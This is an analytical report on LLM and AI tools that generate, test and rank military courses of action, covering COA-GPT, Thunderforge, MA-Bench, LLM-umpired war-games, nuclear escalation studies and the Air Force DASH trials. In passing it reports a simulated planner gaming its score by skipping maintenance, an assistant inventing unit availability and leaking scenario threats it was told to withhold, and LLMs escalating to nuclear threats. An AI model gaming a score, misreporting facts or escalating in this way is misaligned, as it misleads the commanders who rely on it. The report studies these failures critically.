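The scoring rule causes the same problem as the costs in an optimiser. If the simulator rewards each delivery but doesn't penalise wear, the program may learn to skip maintenance. It then delivers plenty of medicine, but by the fifth day several aircraft can't fly home. The program can also learn the habits of its simulated enemy. If that enemy always guards the same bridge, a policy that relies on this will score well in the simulator but do poorly against an enemy that moves.

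Reinforcement learning is also poorly suited to generating several courses of action, because it works toward one best policy. *Automated Generation of Diverse Courses of Actions* rejects end-to-end learning for this reason.

### COA-GPT

An LLM can plan without practice battles because the staff can describe the situation to it in words. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) describe a planning assistant they built this way at the Army Research Laboratory. It works in six steps.

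1. The prompt tells the LLM, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4, that it assists a military commander. It adds a few sentences of doctrine, which list forms of manoeuvre such as envelopment and frontal attack, and the main offensive and defensive tasks.
2. The staff supplies the mission and terrain. In the test, friendly forces had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy all enemy forces and seize an objective on the far side. One version of COA-GPT also received a map image.
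3. The forces go in as structured data, with an identification number, type, side and coordinates for each unit. There were 16 friendly units and 17 enemy ones.
4. The LLM returns a COA in a fixed format, with a name, an explanation of the strategy and one order for every friendly unit. The order is either to move to a point and fight whatever it meets, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The format has room for several COAs.
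5. A person sees the COA drawn on a map and asks for changes in writing, and the LLM revises it.
6. Another program converts the orders into commands for a modified StarCraft II, in which the game's siege tanks stand in for Abrams tanks.

Goecks and Waytowich generated five COAs for each version of the system and ran each one ten times. A plan earned ten points for every unit that crossed a bridge and every enemy unit destroyed, and lost ten for every retreat across a bridge and every friendly unit lost. With text alone and no human feedback, COA-GPT had a higher average score than all the reinforcement-learning programs. With feedback, the version that used the map image scored higher still, and the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average.

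That near-match with the expert is hard to interpret. The expert gave orders by mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT's units each received one order at the start and kept to it even when the situation changed. Coming close under that handicap is impressive. But the enemy's ground units defended fixed positions at the crossings and its aircraft flew a fixed patrol, so an unchanging plan had a much better chance than it would against an enemy that adapted.

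COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than any method it was compared with, and the human expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suspect that the fixed orders caused COA-GPT's heavier losses. A high score could hide these losses, because losing a friendly unit cancelled out destroying an enemy one. A commander whose intent was to keep the force intact would not weigh the two equally.

The test of human feedback was narrow because every COA received the same two messages, whatever it contained. The first message was to attack the enemy's aviation with both friendly aviation units. The second was to send the scout to one bridge, split the other ground forces into two groups and direct them at the enemy's artillery. With these messages, a person had written most of the tactical plan. The better scores show that the LLM could turn instructions into orders for 16 units, which is useful staff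 work, but the test didn't measure how well a commander would spot a flaw in an unfamiliar COA.

COA-GPT can take a new map or a new list of forces without retraining, which is its clearest advantage. It produces a plan in seconds and a final version after a few minutes of discussion. But the 2024 experiment covered only one scenario, so it didn't test how good the plans are when the map changes.

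The Army has since used COA-GPT outside the laboratory, in Project Convergence Capstone 6, its largest experimental exercise, which ran from 17 to 29 July 2026 at Fort Irwin in California. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels could direct the software by drawing on a shared map, which should reduce misunderstandings about their intent. The laboratory published its account during the exercise and gave no figures on the quality of the plans. It next wants to study how such software changes the work of a planning staff and which skills planners will need.

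### Agents that divide the work

Many newer designs split the planning among several agents, LLM-based programs that carry out a series of steps and can use other software. In *Self Generated Wargame AI* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2023), one agent sees the whole battlefield and assigns tasks. Other agents, each responsible for a single playing piece, suggest changes, and the first agent replans until no more suggestions arrive. Sun and colleagues report that the system beat reinforcement-learning and rule-based programs in a small game where a side with six pieces and a side with five raced to a control point.

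Huang and colleagues at Zhengzhou University add a check on physical limits. One of their agents explores routes, another assesses the tactical situation and a third combines the results into a plan. A validator then checks the plan against fixed rules, such as weapon range, and sends faulty parts back for revision. In simulation, the full system raised mission success by 19.4 percent and cut operational cost by 41.7 percent compared with a single LLM that wrote the plan in one step. The system differs from the single LLM in several ways, so these figures don't show how much the rule checks contributed.

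Ordinary rules are good at catching mistakes that a reader would miss. For example, in the sample plan in COA-GPT's prompt, the order for an aviation unit carries the identification number of an infantry unit. A tired officer would probably miss this error in a ten-digit number, but a program that compares the two numbers would always find it.

The Pentagon started buying agent-based planning tools in 2025. That March, its Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, hired Scale AI to lead a prototype called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) lists its parts as Scale AI's agents, Microsoft's LLM technology and Lattice, a software platform from the defence company Anduril. The first users are the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Defense One (2025) reports that these commands plan whole campaigns and allocate resources across a region.

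Thunderforge takes in a plan and data about the operation, and its agents criticize the plan from the viewpoint of different military domains. According to a 2025 IEEE Spectrum passage quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, they point out weaknesses that the human planners may have missed, and were eventually to query internal databases and run the military's own simulations as well. The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, adds that the agents would refine proposed COAs. Criticism leaves officers with their own plan to defend, but they may never form one if the software gives them a finished COA.

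Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises the time Thunderforge saves. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the company's promotional material, the 36% figure refers only to mission analysis, the step before anyone writes a COA.

Agent Network, a targeting project the Pentagon announced in June 2026, uses agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pentagon's AI office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (Soldier Systems Daily, 2026), leads the project. The companies involved include Palantir and Lumbra, a smaller firm whose software coordinates agents.

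The department states that Agent Network doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Its announcement doesn't specify what an option contains. An option might name only a target, or it might also include a weapon, an estimate of civilian harm and the alternative of watching the target for another day. A commander who receives three targets without that alternative can choose among strikes, but must think of waiting themselves.

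Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* gives two objections. The software executive Vishal Sikka argues that an LLM does a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it can't reliably solve tasks that need more. This objection applies mostly to an LLM working alone, because an agent can pass the airfield assignment to an optimiser and report the answer. The second objection, which is harder to answer, comes from an intelligence security official at the department who doesn't work on Agent Network. The official said that many offices were building their own agents and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

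### Invented facts and missing ones

An LLM writes text that fits its prompt and the patterns in its training data. When the prompt lacks a fact that a plan needs, the LLM may make up a plausible one. If asked how to fuel aircraft at a coastal airfield, it might assign "the airfield's two tanker trucks" because airfields commonly have them. No record mentions tanker trucks at this airfield, but the sentence reads like the true ones around it.

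The usual remedy is grounding, which ties the LLM's output to a verified dataset. Before the LLM writes anything, the software searches the dataset for relevant records and adds them to the prompt, with instructions to use only those records and cite them. A staff officer who doubts the claim about the tanker trucks can look for a citation and find none. Some systems search documents, and others search a knowledge base like Palantir's Ontology. Small Wars Journal describes a combination of the two on Vantage, the Army's data platform. In a knowledge base, the coastal airfield has an entry for tanker trucks, and the software can detect and report when that entry is blank.

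Grounding doesn't correct the records, so the LLM will still cite the day-old fuel figure. A recent test of mission analysis also shows that an LLM can fail to use the right records properly even when they are in its prompt.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave twenty LLMs ten to twelve documents on each of ten invented crises. Some reports in the documents were unconfirmed or contradictory. The LLMs had to write the staff's mission analysis in at most 3,000 words, and another LLM graded the results against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. The best model met 62 percent of them. All the documents were in the prompt, so a failed search can't explain the errors.

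About 60 percent of the missed requirements were absent from the analysis, while incorrect or unsupported content accounted for 1.6 percent. In one case, the documents listed seven partner governments and the model wrote only "willing regional partners", which is accurate but doesn't tell a planner which governments to ask for landing rights. Across all the models, the pass rate was 58 percent for facts stated in a single document and 33 percent for judgements that the model had to infer. Listing what the commander still needed to find out was among the weakest steps, with a pass rate of 31 percent. In the airfield case, that step would include an instruction to inspect the coastal runway before anybody lands on it.

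The grading model had no access to the documents and could catch only the mistakes that the experts had anticipated, so the 1.6 percent doesn't measure how often the models invented facts. If an analysis included tanker trucks that didn't exist, the grading model would have missed the error unless someone had written a requirement about them. Each analysis contained, on average, three to five of the mistakes that the experts did anticipate, such as treating an unconfirmed report as a fact. Raising the models' reasoning effort changed their scores by at most 0.08 on a scale where a perfect analysis earns 1, and sometimes lowered them.

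Human planners might also miss a lot, but Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had no human analyses for comparison, because a team needs a week or more to write one. Their employer, Scale AI, sells planning software, though these results are unfavorable to the technology. The test also revealed a failure that no human staff would produce. The content filter on one commercial model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off every analysis of one crisis and four of five analyses of another in mid-sentence, without explanation. A headquarters that depends on an outside company's model may not discover such a limit until it needs the plan.

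### Ten options that are one idea

A staff can ask an LLM for ten COAs as easily as for three. In the airfield case, it might receive plans to send fuel trucks along the coast road by day, to send them by night, to use larger trucks, and seven similar plans. All ten would fail if an aftershock closed the coast road, so they protect the commander against that risk no better than a single plan would.

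Several factors make the COAs that an LLM generates more alike. Every COA starts from the same prompt, with the same facts, assumptions and passages of doctrine. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites research that found less variety of concepts after developers trained models to follow human preferences, and other work in which fixed output templates reduced variety. COA-GPT uses such a template. It instructs the LLM to explain why each COA differs significantly from the others, but an LLM can write that explanation for two nearly identical plans.

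Asking several companies' models may not help either. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that individual LLMs repeat themselves and that different LLMs give similar answers. When researchers asked each of 25 models 50 times for a metaphor about time, the answers fell into two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that answers to the same question will always look somewhat alike, so a fair test needs a baseline of answers to that question that express different ideas. The objection is sound, but pairs of answers in the original study still crossed the threshold for high similarity two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

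In *IDEAFix* (2026), particular prompts and keywords made single ideas more unusual, but the models' solutions as a group remained similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology. None of these studies looked at military plans. A plan has to obey more constraints than a metaphor, which could make COAs even more alike, or more varied where the few feasible plans differ from one another.

Optimisers also produce options that are too similar. With the fuel rule in place, the best plan for the last three aircraft takes 206 minutes and puts the turboprop at the coast and the jet inland. The second-best plan takes 218 minutes and swaps those two aircraft. An American staff would reject the pair as not distinguishable, but a program that ranks plans by time will list them one after the other.

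*From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) describes a method for generating different plans, in which the software produces a plan, bans that plan's behaviour, and searches again until it has as many plans as the user wants. A person must first choose which features make two plans different. Suppose the first plan brings fuel in by the coast road. If the staff chose how the fuel arrives as the feature, the second plan can't use that road, and the program has to look for a ship, a pipeline or another airfield. If they chose the hour of departure instead, the program will return different timetables for the same trucks on the same road.

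## How options are tested and ranked before a commander sees them

A commander and staff can usually evaluate only two or three COAs (Gallitelli, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*), so a staff with ten machine-generated COAs has to discard most of them. To decide which to keep, the staff or its software plays each COA against an enemy, scores the results and adds up the scores. Any of these steps can eliminate a good COA, and the commander may never learn that it existed.

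### Playing a plan against an enemy

In a staff war-game, officers talk through the moves, while a computer simulation works them out from rules. In the usual arrangement, as Park and colleagues describe it, the simulation plays each friendly course of action (COA) against the enemy COA that the staff considers most likely, and estimates the chance of success. For a large force, it divides the map into hexagons or squares and gives each unit a single number for its combat power instead of modeling every soldier and vehicle. The result of a clash between two units therefore depends largely on their combat power numbers.

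The test is quick, and a staff can repeat it as often as it likes. But like Deep Green's planned simulator, it can't warn of an aftershock that nobody included in it. The choice of enemy course of action also limits the test, because a plan that works against the most likely attack may fail against a less likely one.

An LLM can run a war-game without a rule for every event. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a program in which an LLM plays each side and also acts as umpire. The players write their plans without seeing each other's, and the umpire combines the plans into a story of what happens next. To get events that neither player had ordered, such as riots, Hogan and Brennen only had to add "Include unexpected consequences" to the umpire's instructions. An umpire like this might close the coast road in one run without anyone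 suggesting it, and leave it open in the next.

In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much such rulings vary. He took 378 player actions from nine games about an AI security incident, kept the dice rolls fixed and changed only how the umpire ruled. Rerunning an LLM changed 3 to 6 percent of the outcomes when it could only adjust a number from a rulebook, and 14 to 16 percent when it set the number by its own judgement.

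A panel of four LLM judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8 because most of the reversals cancelled out. Two tests of a course of action could therefore produce nearly the same success rate but different results for individual steps. A commander deciding which step to reinforce would need the individual rulings. Epstein measured how stable the rulings were, not whether they were right, and a rulebook can be stable while giving the same wrong answer every time.

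### What a score counts

To rank simulated plans by a single number, somebody must first decide how much each event counts, such as losing a unit or taking ground. In COA-GPT's simulator, losing a friendly unit subtracted ten points from the score, the same number that destroying an enemy unit added. Goecks and Waytowich describe the score as tailored to the mission, but they don't report that any commander chose to weight the two losses equally.

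Suppose one plan destroys twelve enemy units and loses eight friendly ones, while another destroys five and loses one. If each enemy unit destroyed adds 10 points and each friendly unit lost subtracts 10, both plans score 40, ignoring bridge crossings. A commander who expects reinforcements tomorrow might accept the first plan, but one who must hold the ground alone for a month would probably find it ruinous. If each friendly loss subtracted 20 points instead, the first plan would score −40 and the second 30.

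Under this scoring rule, a plan gained as many points when a unit crossed a bridge as it lost when a unit was destroyed. A unit that crossed and then fell to enemy fire therefore had a net score of zero, the same as a unit that never moved. If it destroyed one enemy unit before it fell, the plan came out ten points ahead. The rule gave scouts and tanks equal value. The published version lists no points for seizing an objective in the corner of the map, which was the final step of the mission.

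Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, compares this kind of scoring to the body count, which American forces used to measure progress in Vietnam. Units exaggerated enemy deaths to please their superiors, and the totals were a poor guide to the enemy's will to keep fighting. He cites a book by General Douglas Kinnard, who found that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure.

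If destroyed units earn points, a program that searches for high scores will tend to favour plans that destroy many of them. It may pass over a plan that goes around the enemy and makes fighting unnecessary. Gallitelli accepts that planners need numbers, for instance to judge whether a force is large enough for its task. He wants the software to attach a range of risk to each score, so that the score doesn't look more certain than it is.

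### Weights that pick the winner

A staff can use a decision matrix to compare courses of action (COAs) on several criteria. They score each COA on each criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's weight and add up the results. If higher scores are better, a 7 for low losses means fewer losses than a 4.

| Criterion | COA A | COA B | Weights that favour speed | Weights that treat speed and losses equally |
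|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Low losses | 4 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Flexibility | 5 | 6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Total for A** | | | **6.7** | **6.2** |
| **Total for B** | | | **6.3** | **6.4** |

With the weights that favour speed, A's total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 6.7, and B's is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 6 = 6.3. Moving 0.1 of the total weight from speed to low losses puts B ahead, although neither plan has changed.

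The tipping point is easy to find. Keep flexibility at 0.2 and let w be the weight on speed, which leaves 0.8 − w for low losses. A's lead over B is then

3w − 3(0.8 − w) − 0.2 = 6w − 2.6

This is zero when w is about 0.43. A therefore wins if speed has a weight of 0.45 and loses if it has a weight of 0.42, and few commanders could say which weight better expresses the intent. The ranking is just as sensitive to the scores, which may be an officer's guesses. With the weights that favour speed, changing A's speed score from 9 to 8 lowers its total to 6.2, below B's 6.3.

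Adding a plan that nobody would choose can change which plan ranks first. If the software rescales every criterion so that the best plan on the list gets 1 and the worst gets 0, A and B tie at 0.5 with the weights that favour speed. Now add a COA C that is no better than A or B at anything. If C scores 3 for speed, 4 for low losses and 5 for flexibility, B beats A by 0.75 to 0.5. If C scores 6, 1 and 5, A beats B by 0.65 to 0.5. A staff that adds an inferior third option to fill out the list may therefore unknowingly determine which of the other two ranks first.

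A commander's intent implies how much weight each criterion should carry, but rarely includes numbers. If the commander doesn't supply the weights, a staff officer will, or the software will use its developers' default values. Ideally, the commander should set them before anybody sees the options' total scores, because someone who has seen the totals can easily choose weights that justify a favourite.

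It would also help to show the commander how easily the ranking could change. Scores such as "A 6.7, B 6.3" look like a settled result, and any ranked list already influences its reader. Adding that B wins if speed gets a weight below 0.43 would show that the outcome depends on how much this commander values speed over lives, a decision that no staff or program should make unnoticed.

The design that Park and colleagues propose would make this harder to see, because the software selects the COA with the highest chance of success and only then examines its strengths and weaknesses in detail. They do want the software to explain each predicted outcome and show in which phase of the battle an advantage appeared. A commander could then see why A was faster, but not why being faster was worth more than losing fewer people.

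### An assistant that took attention from the task

An LLM can also help people judge what to do next while events are unfolding. Price, Coutino and colleagues tested such an assistant in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (2025), a joint project of the simulation company CAE and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl).

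Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, protected a simulated industrial site by responding to intruders, attacks, accidents and false alarms. The participants had a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each person did the task four times, with and without the assistant, under low and high demand. Low demand meant five threats, one after another, over ten minutes, while high demand meant fourteen that could overlap.

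The assistant used three OpenAI models. The first took about two minutes at the start to write a full course of action, which the participants didn't see. A second, faster model used it to suggest a next step whenever the situation changed, and a third answered typed questions.

| Average result | Low demand, no assistant | Low demand, assistant | High demand, no assistant | High demand, assistant |
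|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats investigated | 100% | 96% | 83.6% | 67.1% |
| Threats resolved | 80% | 76% | 42.1% | 41.4% |
| Reported workload (higher is worse) | 38.6 | 50.9 | 65.9 | 70.7 |

The assistant didn't improve any of these results. Under high demand, it significantly reduced the share of threats that participants investigated, leaving about two more of the fourteen uninvestigated. Price and colleagues call performance "comparable across conditions", which fits the results for threats resolved but not this drop. Eye tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant's text, which left less time for the map and may explain the drop. They could question the assistant's advice but rarely did, asking roughly one specific question per run.

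The research team thought most of the suggestions credible, though it didn't measure their accuracy. Some were wrong. The assistant placed the main entrance on the north side of the site, although nobody had given it the location and the map showed water to the north. When a participant asked about more armed units, it confirmed that they were available, but there was only one.

The experiment used ten novices, a simple task and an unpolished display, so it is weak evidence about what a trained staff could do with a better tool. The assistant also suggested single steps rather than ranking whole courses of action. Still, the experiment shows that mostly sensible advice can take up more attention than it saves.

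The model that wrote the initial plan had processed the scenario files, so the assistant could reveal upcoming threats to anyone who asked. The developers instructed it not to, with mixed success. This fault matters for testing a COA because a planner that has the enemy's moves in advance can score very well against them without being good at planning.

### An enemy the planner already knows

Testing against a scripted enemy can make a plan look better than it is, even if the planner doesn't know the script. Goecks and Waytowich ran each COA-GPT plan ten times, but they note that StarCraft II is mostly deterministic and that the variation in their results came from differences between the plans. Ten runs of one plan were therefore close to ten repeats of the same battle against the same fixed defences, and they are little evidence of what would happen if the enemy moved. Goecks and Waytowich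 hope to use a more dynamic opponent in future.

An AI model could replace the scripted enemy. Park and colleagues suggest that the model that generates friendly courses of action could also generate the enemy's, if it has learned the enemy's doctrine. This saves effort, but it also gives the simulated enemy the planner's blind spots. If the model doesn't identify a coast road as a weak point, for example, its plan leaves the road unguarded and its simulated enemy doesn't attack there, so the plan passes the test despite the weakness.

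Suppose the planning model misses 30 of every 100 weaknesses in its plans. An equally able opponent model whose errors are unrelated to the planner's would miss 9 of those 30. If it had the same gaps as the planner, it would miss all 30.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had LLMs play the leaders of rival nuclear powers on an escalation ladder that ran up to 1,000, where 450 marked the use of tactical nuclear weapons. In a scenario about an alliance, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, at 125. When it played the same scenario against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the game reached 575 and ended after 19 turns. A staff that used GPT-5.2 for both sides would have concluded that the crisis was stable.

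GPT-5.2 also misread its opponent. Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, apparently on purpose, and GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration". Payne calls this projection, because a cautious player assumed that an aggressive one must be making a mistake. Each pairing played the alliance scenario only once, so this example can illustrate how a test misleads but can't establish how often that happens.

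### How LLMs behave in simulated crises

Early evidence suggested that LLMs lean toward force, which matters if they are to play enemies or rank options. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which five LLMs made military and foreign-policy decisions for simulated nations. All of them escalated, sometimes with little warning, though peaceful actions were still more common than violent ones and nuclear strikes were rare. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared LLMs with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the LLMs were significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

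A simulated enemy's aggression can depend on how someone happened to describe it in a sentence or two of instructions. In Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen simulated two invented countries that both wanted the same province. When both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, 1 run in 20 ended in armed conflict. When one leader had those instructions and the other had permission to start a war to get the province, 4 in 20 did. When both had permission to start a war, 14 in 20 did. It isn't surprising that players with permission to start wars start more of them, and Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw numbers.

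The 2026 studies used much stronger models. Payne ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but never made any. In 95 percent of the games, at least one side reached or passed the escalation step for using tactical nuclear weapons, though some of the higher steps were threats rather than strikes. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of a rule that occasionally replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent accidents.

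Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. The median of its highest step rose from 175 in open-ended games to 900 in games with a deadline. A staff that tested GPT-5.2 in an unhurried exercise would have misjudged how it behaves when time is short.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese LLMs with single questions instead of long games. It used 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and varied which country was making the decision. The models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, they chose a nuclear threat or strike in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, though almost all of these were threats.

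All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Nuclear options made up 31 percent of the answers when the model was advising North Korea and about 10 percent when it was advising the United States.

There are good reasons not to read these results as forecasts of war. Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial. Every game ended with a winner, and some prompts told the leader that an opportunity might not come again, so a refusal to give ground may partly reflect the game's design. His deadlines also came with different stories, so the effect of time is hard to isolate.

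Jensen and colleagues offered only five options in the escalation scenarios and left out private signals and requests for more information. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of these prompts, the models picked it in 19 percent of answers. No human experts answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent. Some of the differences between countries in the models' answers may be correct, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

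Other studies don't find that LLMs simply favor force. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six LLMs with people in four crisis simulations. The models' choices were similar to people's at first and then diverged. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation, with little reasoning about an adversary. In a simulated enemy, which has to look for ways to hurt the plan, this would be the opposite fault from excessive aggression. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses LLMs to study theories of international relations and does not primarily aim to claim that they directly mirror human decision-makers or states. A staff that uses an LLM to play a real opponent relies on that resemblance.

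For ranking COAs, inconsistency is probably a worse problem than aggression. A staff can allow for a system that always leans toward force, but not for one that recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next, especially if the staff runs it only once. The staff could run the ranking twenty times and tell the commander how often each COA came first, which would expose the inconsistency. But a consistent system can still give bad advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers to the escalation prompts and also chose nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

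### Knowing why a plan works

Operational art is the skill of arranging battles and movements so that together they achieve the purpose of a campaign, and it depends on knowing why a plan works. In the airfield case, the coastal plan produces more deliveries because the flights are shorter, but only while fuel arrives by road. A commander who knows this will guard the road and look for a ship in case the road closes. With only the plan's score of 6.7, the commander wouldn't know what to protect. Gallitelli similarly complains that military metrics in general fail to connect tactical results to strategic goals. A force can therefore score well on every metric without achieving those goals.

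Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, argue that command requires abduction, which means inferring what is going on in a situation that has no precedent, and that LLMs can't do this because they extend patterns from their training data. They describe an exercise at the US Army War College in July 2025, in which students wrote American responses to a Chinese cyberattack. The facilitator noticed that neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, but the LLM never suggested that the students should consider it.

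But the students had also missed Taiwan, so the episode is better evidence for having an experienced outsider in the room than for a limit on machines. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and an omission by one model, a version of GPT-4o, can't establish a limit on all LLMs. Playing out a plan can also reveal its flaws. In another of their games, the same software proposed a plan that looked valid but ignored a shortage of resources, and the players discovered the problem about thirty minutes into the game.

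Defenders of simulation can reply that staff war-games also simplify. In the 1820s, Prussian officers playing *Kriegsspiel* settled clashes with tables and dice. By the 1870s many umpires used their own judgement instead because the rules were too slow, and Epstein notes that this introduced other biases. He cites Stephen Downes-Martin, a war-gaming specialist, who considers the umpire the dominant player because the umpire decides what the other players treat as real. A major who helps write the plan and then plays the enemy brings the same assumptions to both jobs, a problem that also arises when both jobs use the same model. Many staffs that are short of time don't war-game at all.

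The reply works against anyone who compares a crude score with an ideal staff. Still, people around a table can stop the game and ask whoever made the ruling to explain why the fuel trucks got through. Few tired staffs would replay the five days with the road closed on the first day, then on the second, and so on, but software can do this to show which plans depend on the road.

One of the remedies Epstein takes from war-gaming is to have the umpire record a reason for every ruling, which works whether the umpire is a person or a machine. An officer who reads the record might find that option A outscored option B because of a single ruling that assumed the coast road stayed open.

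## What trials show about the speed and quality of machine-made options

Simulating a plan can show that it is weak, but not whether crews do better with planning software than without it. Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested this in a series of two-week trials in Las Vegas, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), by comparing crews with and without the software. Most participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. They decide in minutes, whereas a joint staff may plan for days, so DASH covers smaller and faster decisions than a full staff process.

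The trials follow an Air Force model that splits command into 52 decisions. Thirteen of these belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, and the 2025 trials tested three consecutive ones. If a transport aircraft is running short of fuel, "perceive actionable entity" means working out the possible responses, such as refuelling it in the air or diverting it. "Match effectors" means picking the best asset for the job, perhaps a particular tanker. "Generate battle courses of action" means adding whatever else the job needs, such as an escort, a route and a meeting time.

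| Trial | Date | Task for the software | Software teams | Crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | April 2025 | List possible actions, such as attack, rescue or resupply | Four companies, one military team | US, Canada |
| DASH 2 | July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | Six companies, one military team | US |
| DASH 3 | September 2025 | Generate COAs | Six companies, one military team | US, Canada, UK |
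| MASH | May 2026 | All three tasks in a chain | Six companies, one military team | US Air Force and Space Force |
| DASH | July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets and generate COAs | Company and military teams | US Air Force and Space Force |

In a typical two-week trial, crews first work through a scenario with the tools they use at their home bases. Developers watch, write software, and try it out with the crews in further simulations. The organisers then compare the results with the first run. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, Lieutenant Colonel Wesley Schultz, who helps run the trials, calls them experiments rather than tests because people go into a test "expecting to pass." The Air Force uses the results to write requirements for software it may buy later. Rough figures are suitable for that purpose,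 but press releases have since presented the same figures as evidence that machines plan better than people.

### DASH 1: seven times faster

Crews in DASH 1 reached decisions in an average of a seventh of the time with the software, according to an official Air Force account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team in charge, said its errors were "on par with human error".

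If Cannon meant the error rate, the number of wrong answers tripled too. For example, if a crew makes 20 proposals and 15 are valid, software that makes 60 with the same error rate will get 45 right and 15 wrong. Someone then has to find 15 wrong proposals instead of five.

The crews also used the software second, after practising on a similar scenario without it. Practice may explain part of the sevenfold gain, though probably not all of it. The organisers could have separated the two effects by having half the crews start with the software.

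### DASH 2: ten options in eight seconds

In DASH 2, the software produced ten COAs in roughly eight seconds, while the human crew took 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force gave these figures in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. These COAs were mostly matches between weapons and targets, which are much smaller products than a staff's plan for a mission.

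Other officials' figures don't match his. Sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as eight seconds, but in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who by then led the Air Force team, described the software as sixteen times faster. Ohlund also reported thirty times as many solutions, but ten is only about three times as many as three. One crew member remembered the process taking about ten minutes without software. Perhaps each was describing a different tool or a different part of the job. The software was certainly much faster, but the figures are too inconsistent to support a particular multiple.

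Two companies' tools each generated and ranked more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, and Ohlund predicted that a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Even at 90 percent, about 30 of every 300 options would not work.

As an example of the kind of option that failed, General Claude described the software proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud. Thick cloud absorbs and scatters the heat radiation that such a sensor detects, so the weapon might never find the target. The match would be useless even if the aircraft was in range, the weapon was available and the warhead was the right size. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that subtle errors like this are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct.

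The error resembles the plan that sent a piston aircraft to an airfield without aviation gasoline. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, then commander of the squadron that hosts DASH, told DefenseScoop that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force hadn't given the software any weather variables. A battle manager thinks about weather without being told to. General Claude also blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks. A rule against firing infrared weapons through cloud would be easy to write, but it is hard to think of every such rule before it is needed and to keep the software supplied with current cloud reports.

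### DASH 3: 97 percent against 48

DASH 3 produced the strongest result in the software's favour. Its problems included an airstrike, protecting a drifting Navy ship and redirecting aircraft after damage to their home base. Crews typically took about 19 minutes to generate COAs. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that AI systems took under a minute. Evaluators judged 48 percent of the crews' COAs viable, meaning that a force could carry them out with the units, weapons and conditions given, compared with 97 percent for the best tool. Ohlund's team saw no invented facts in the AI systems' output.

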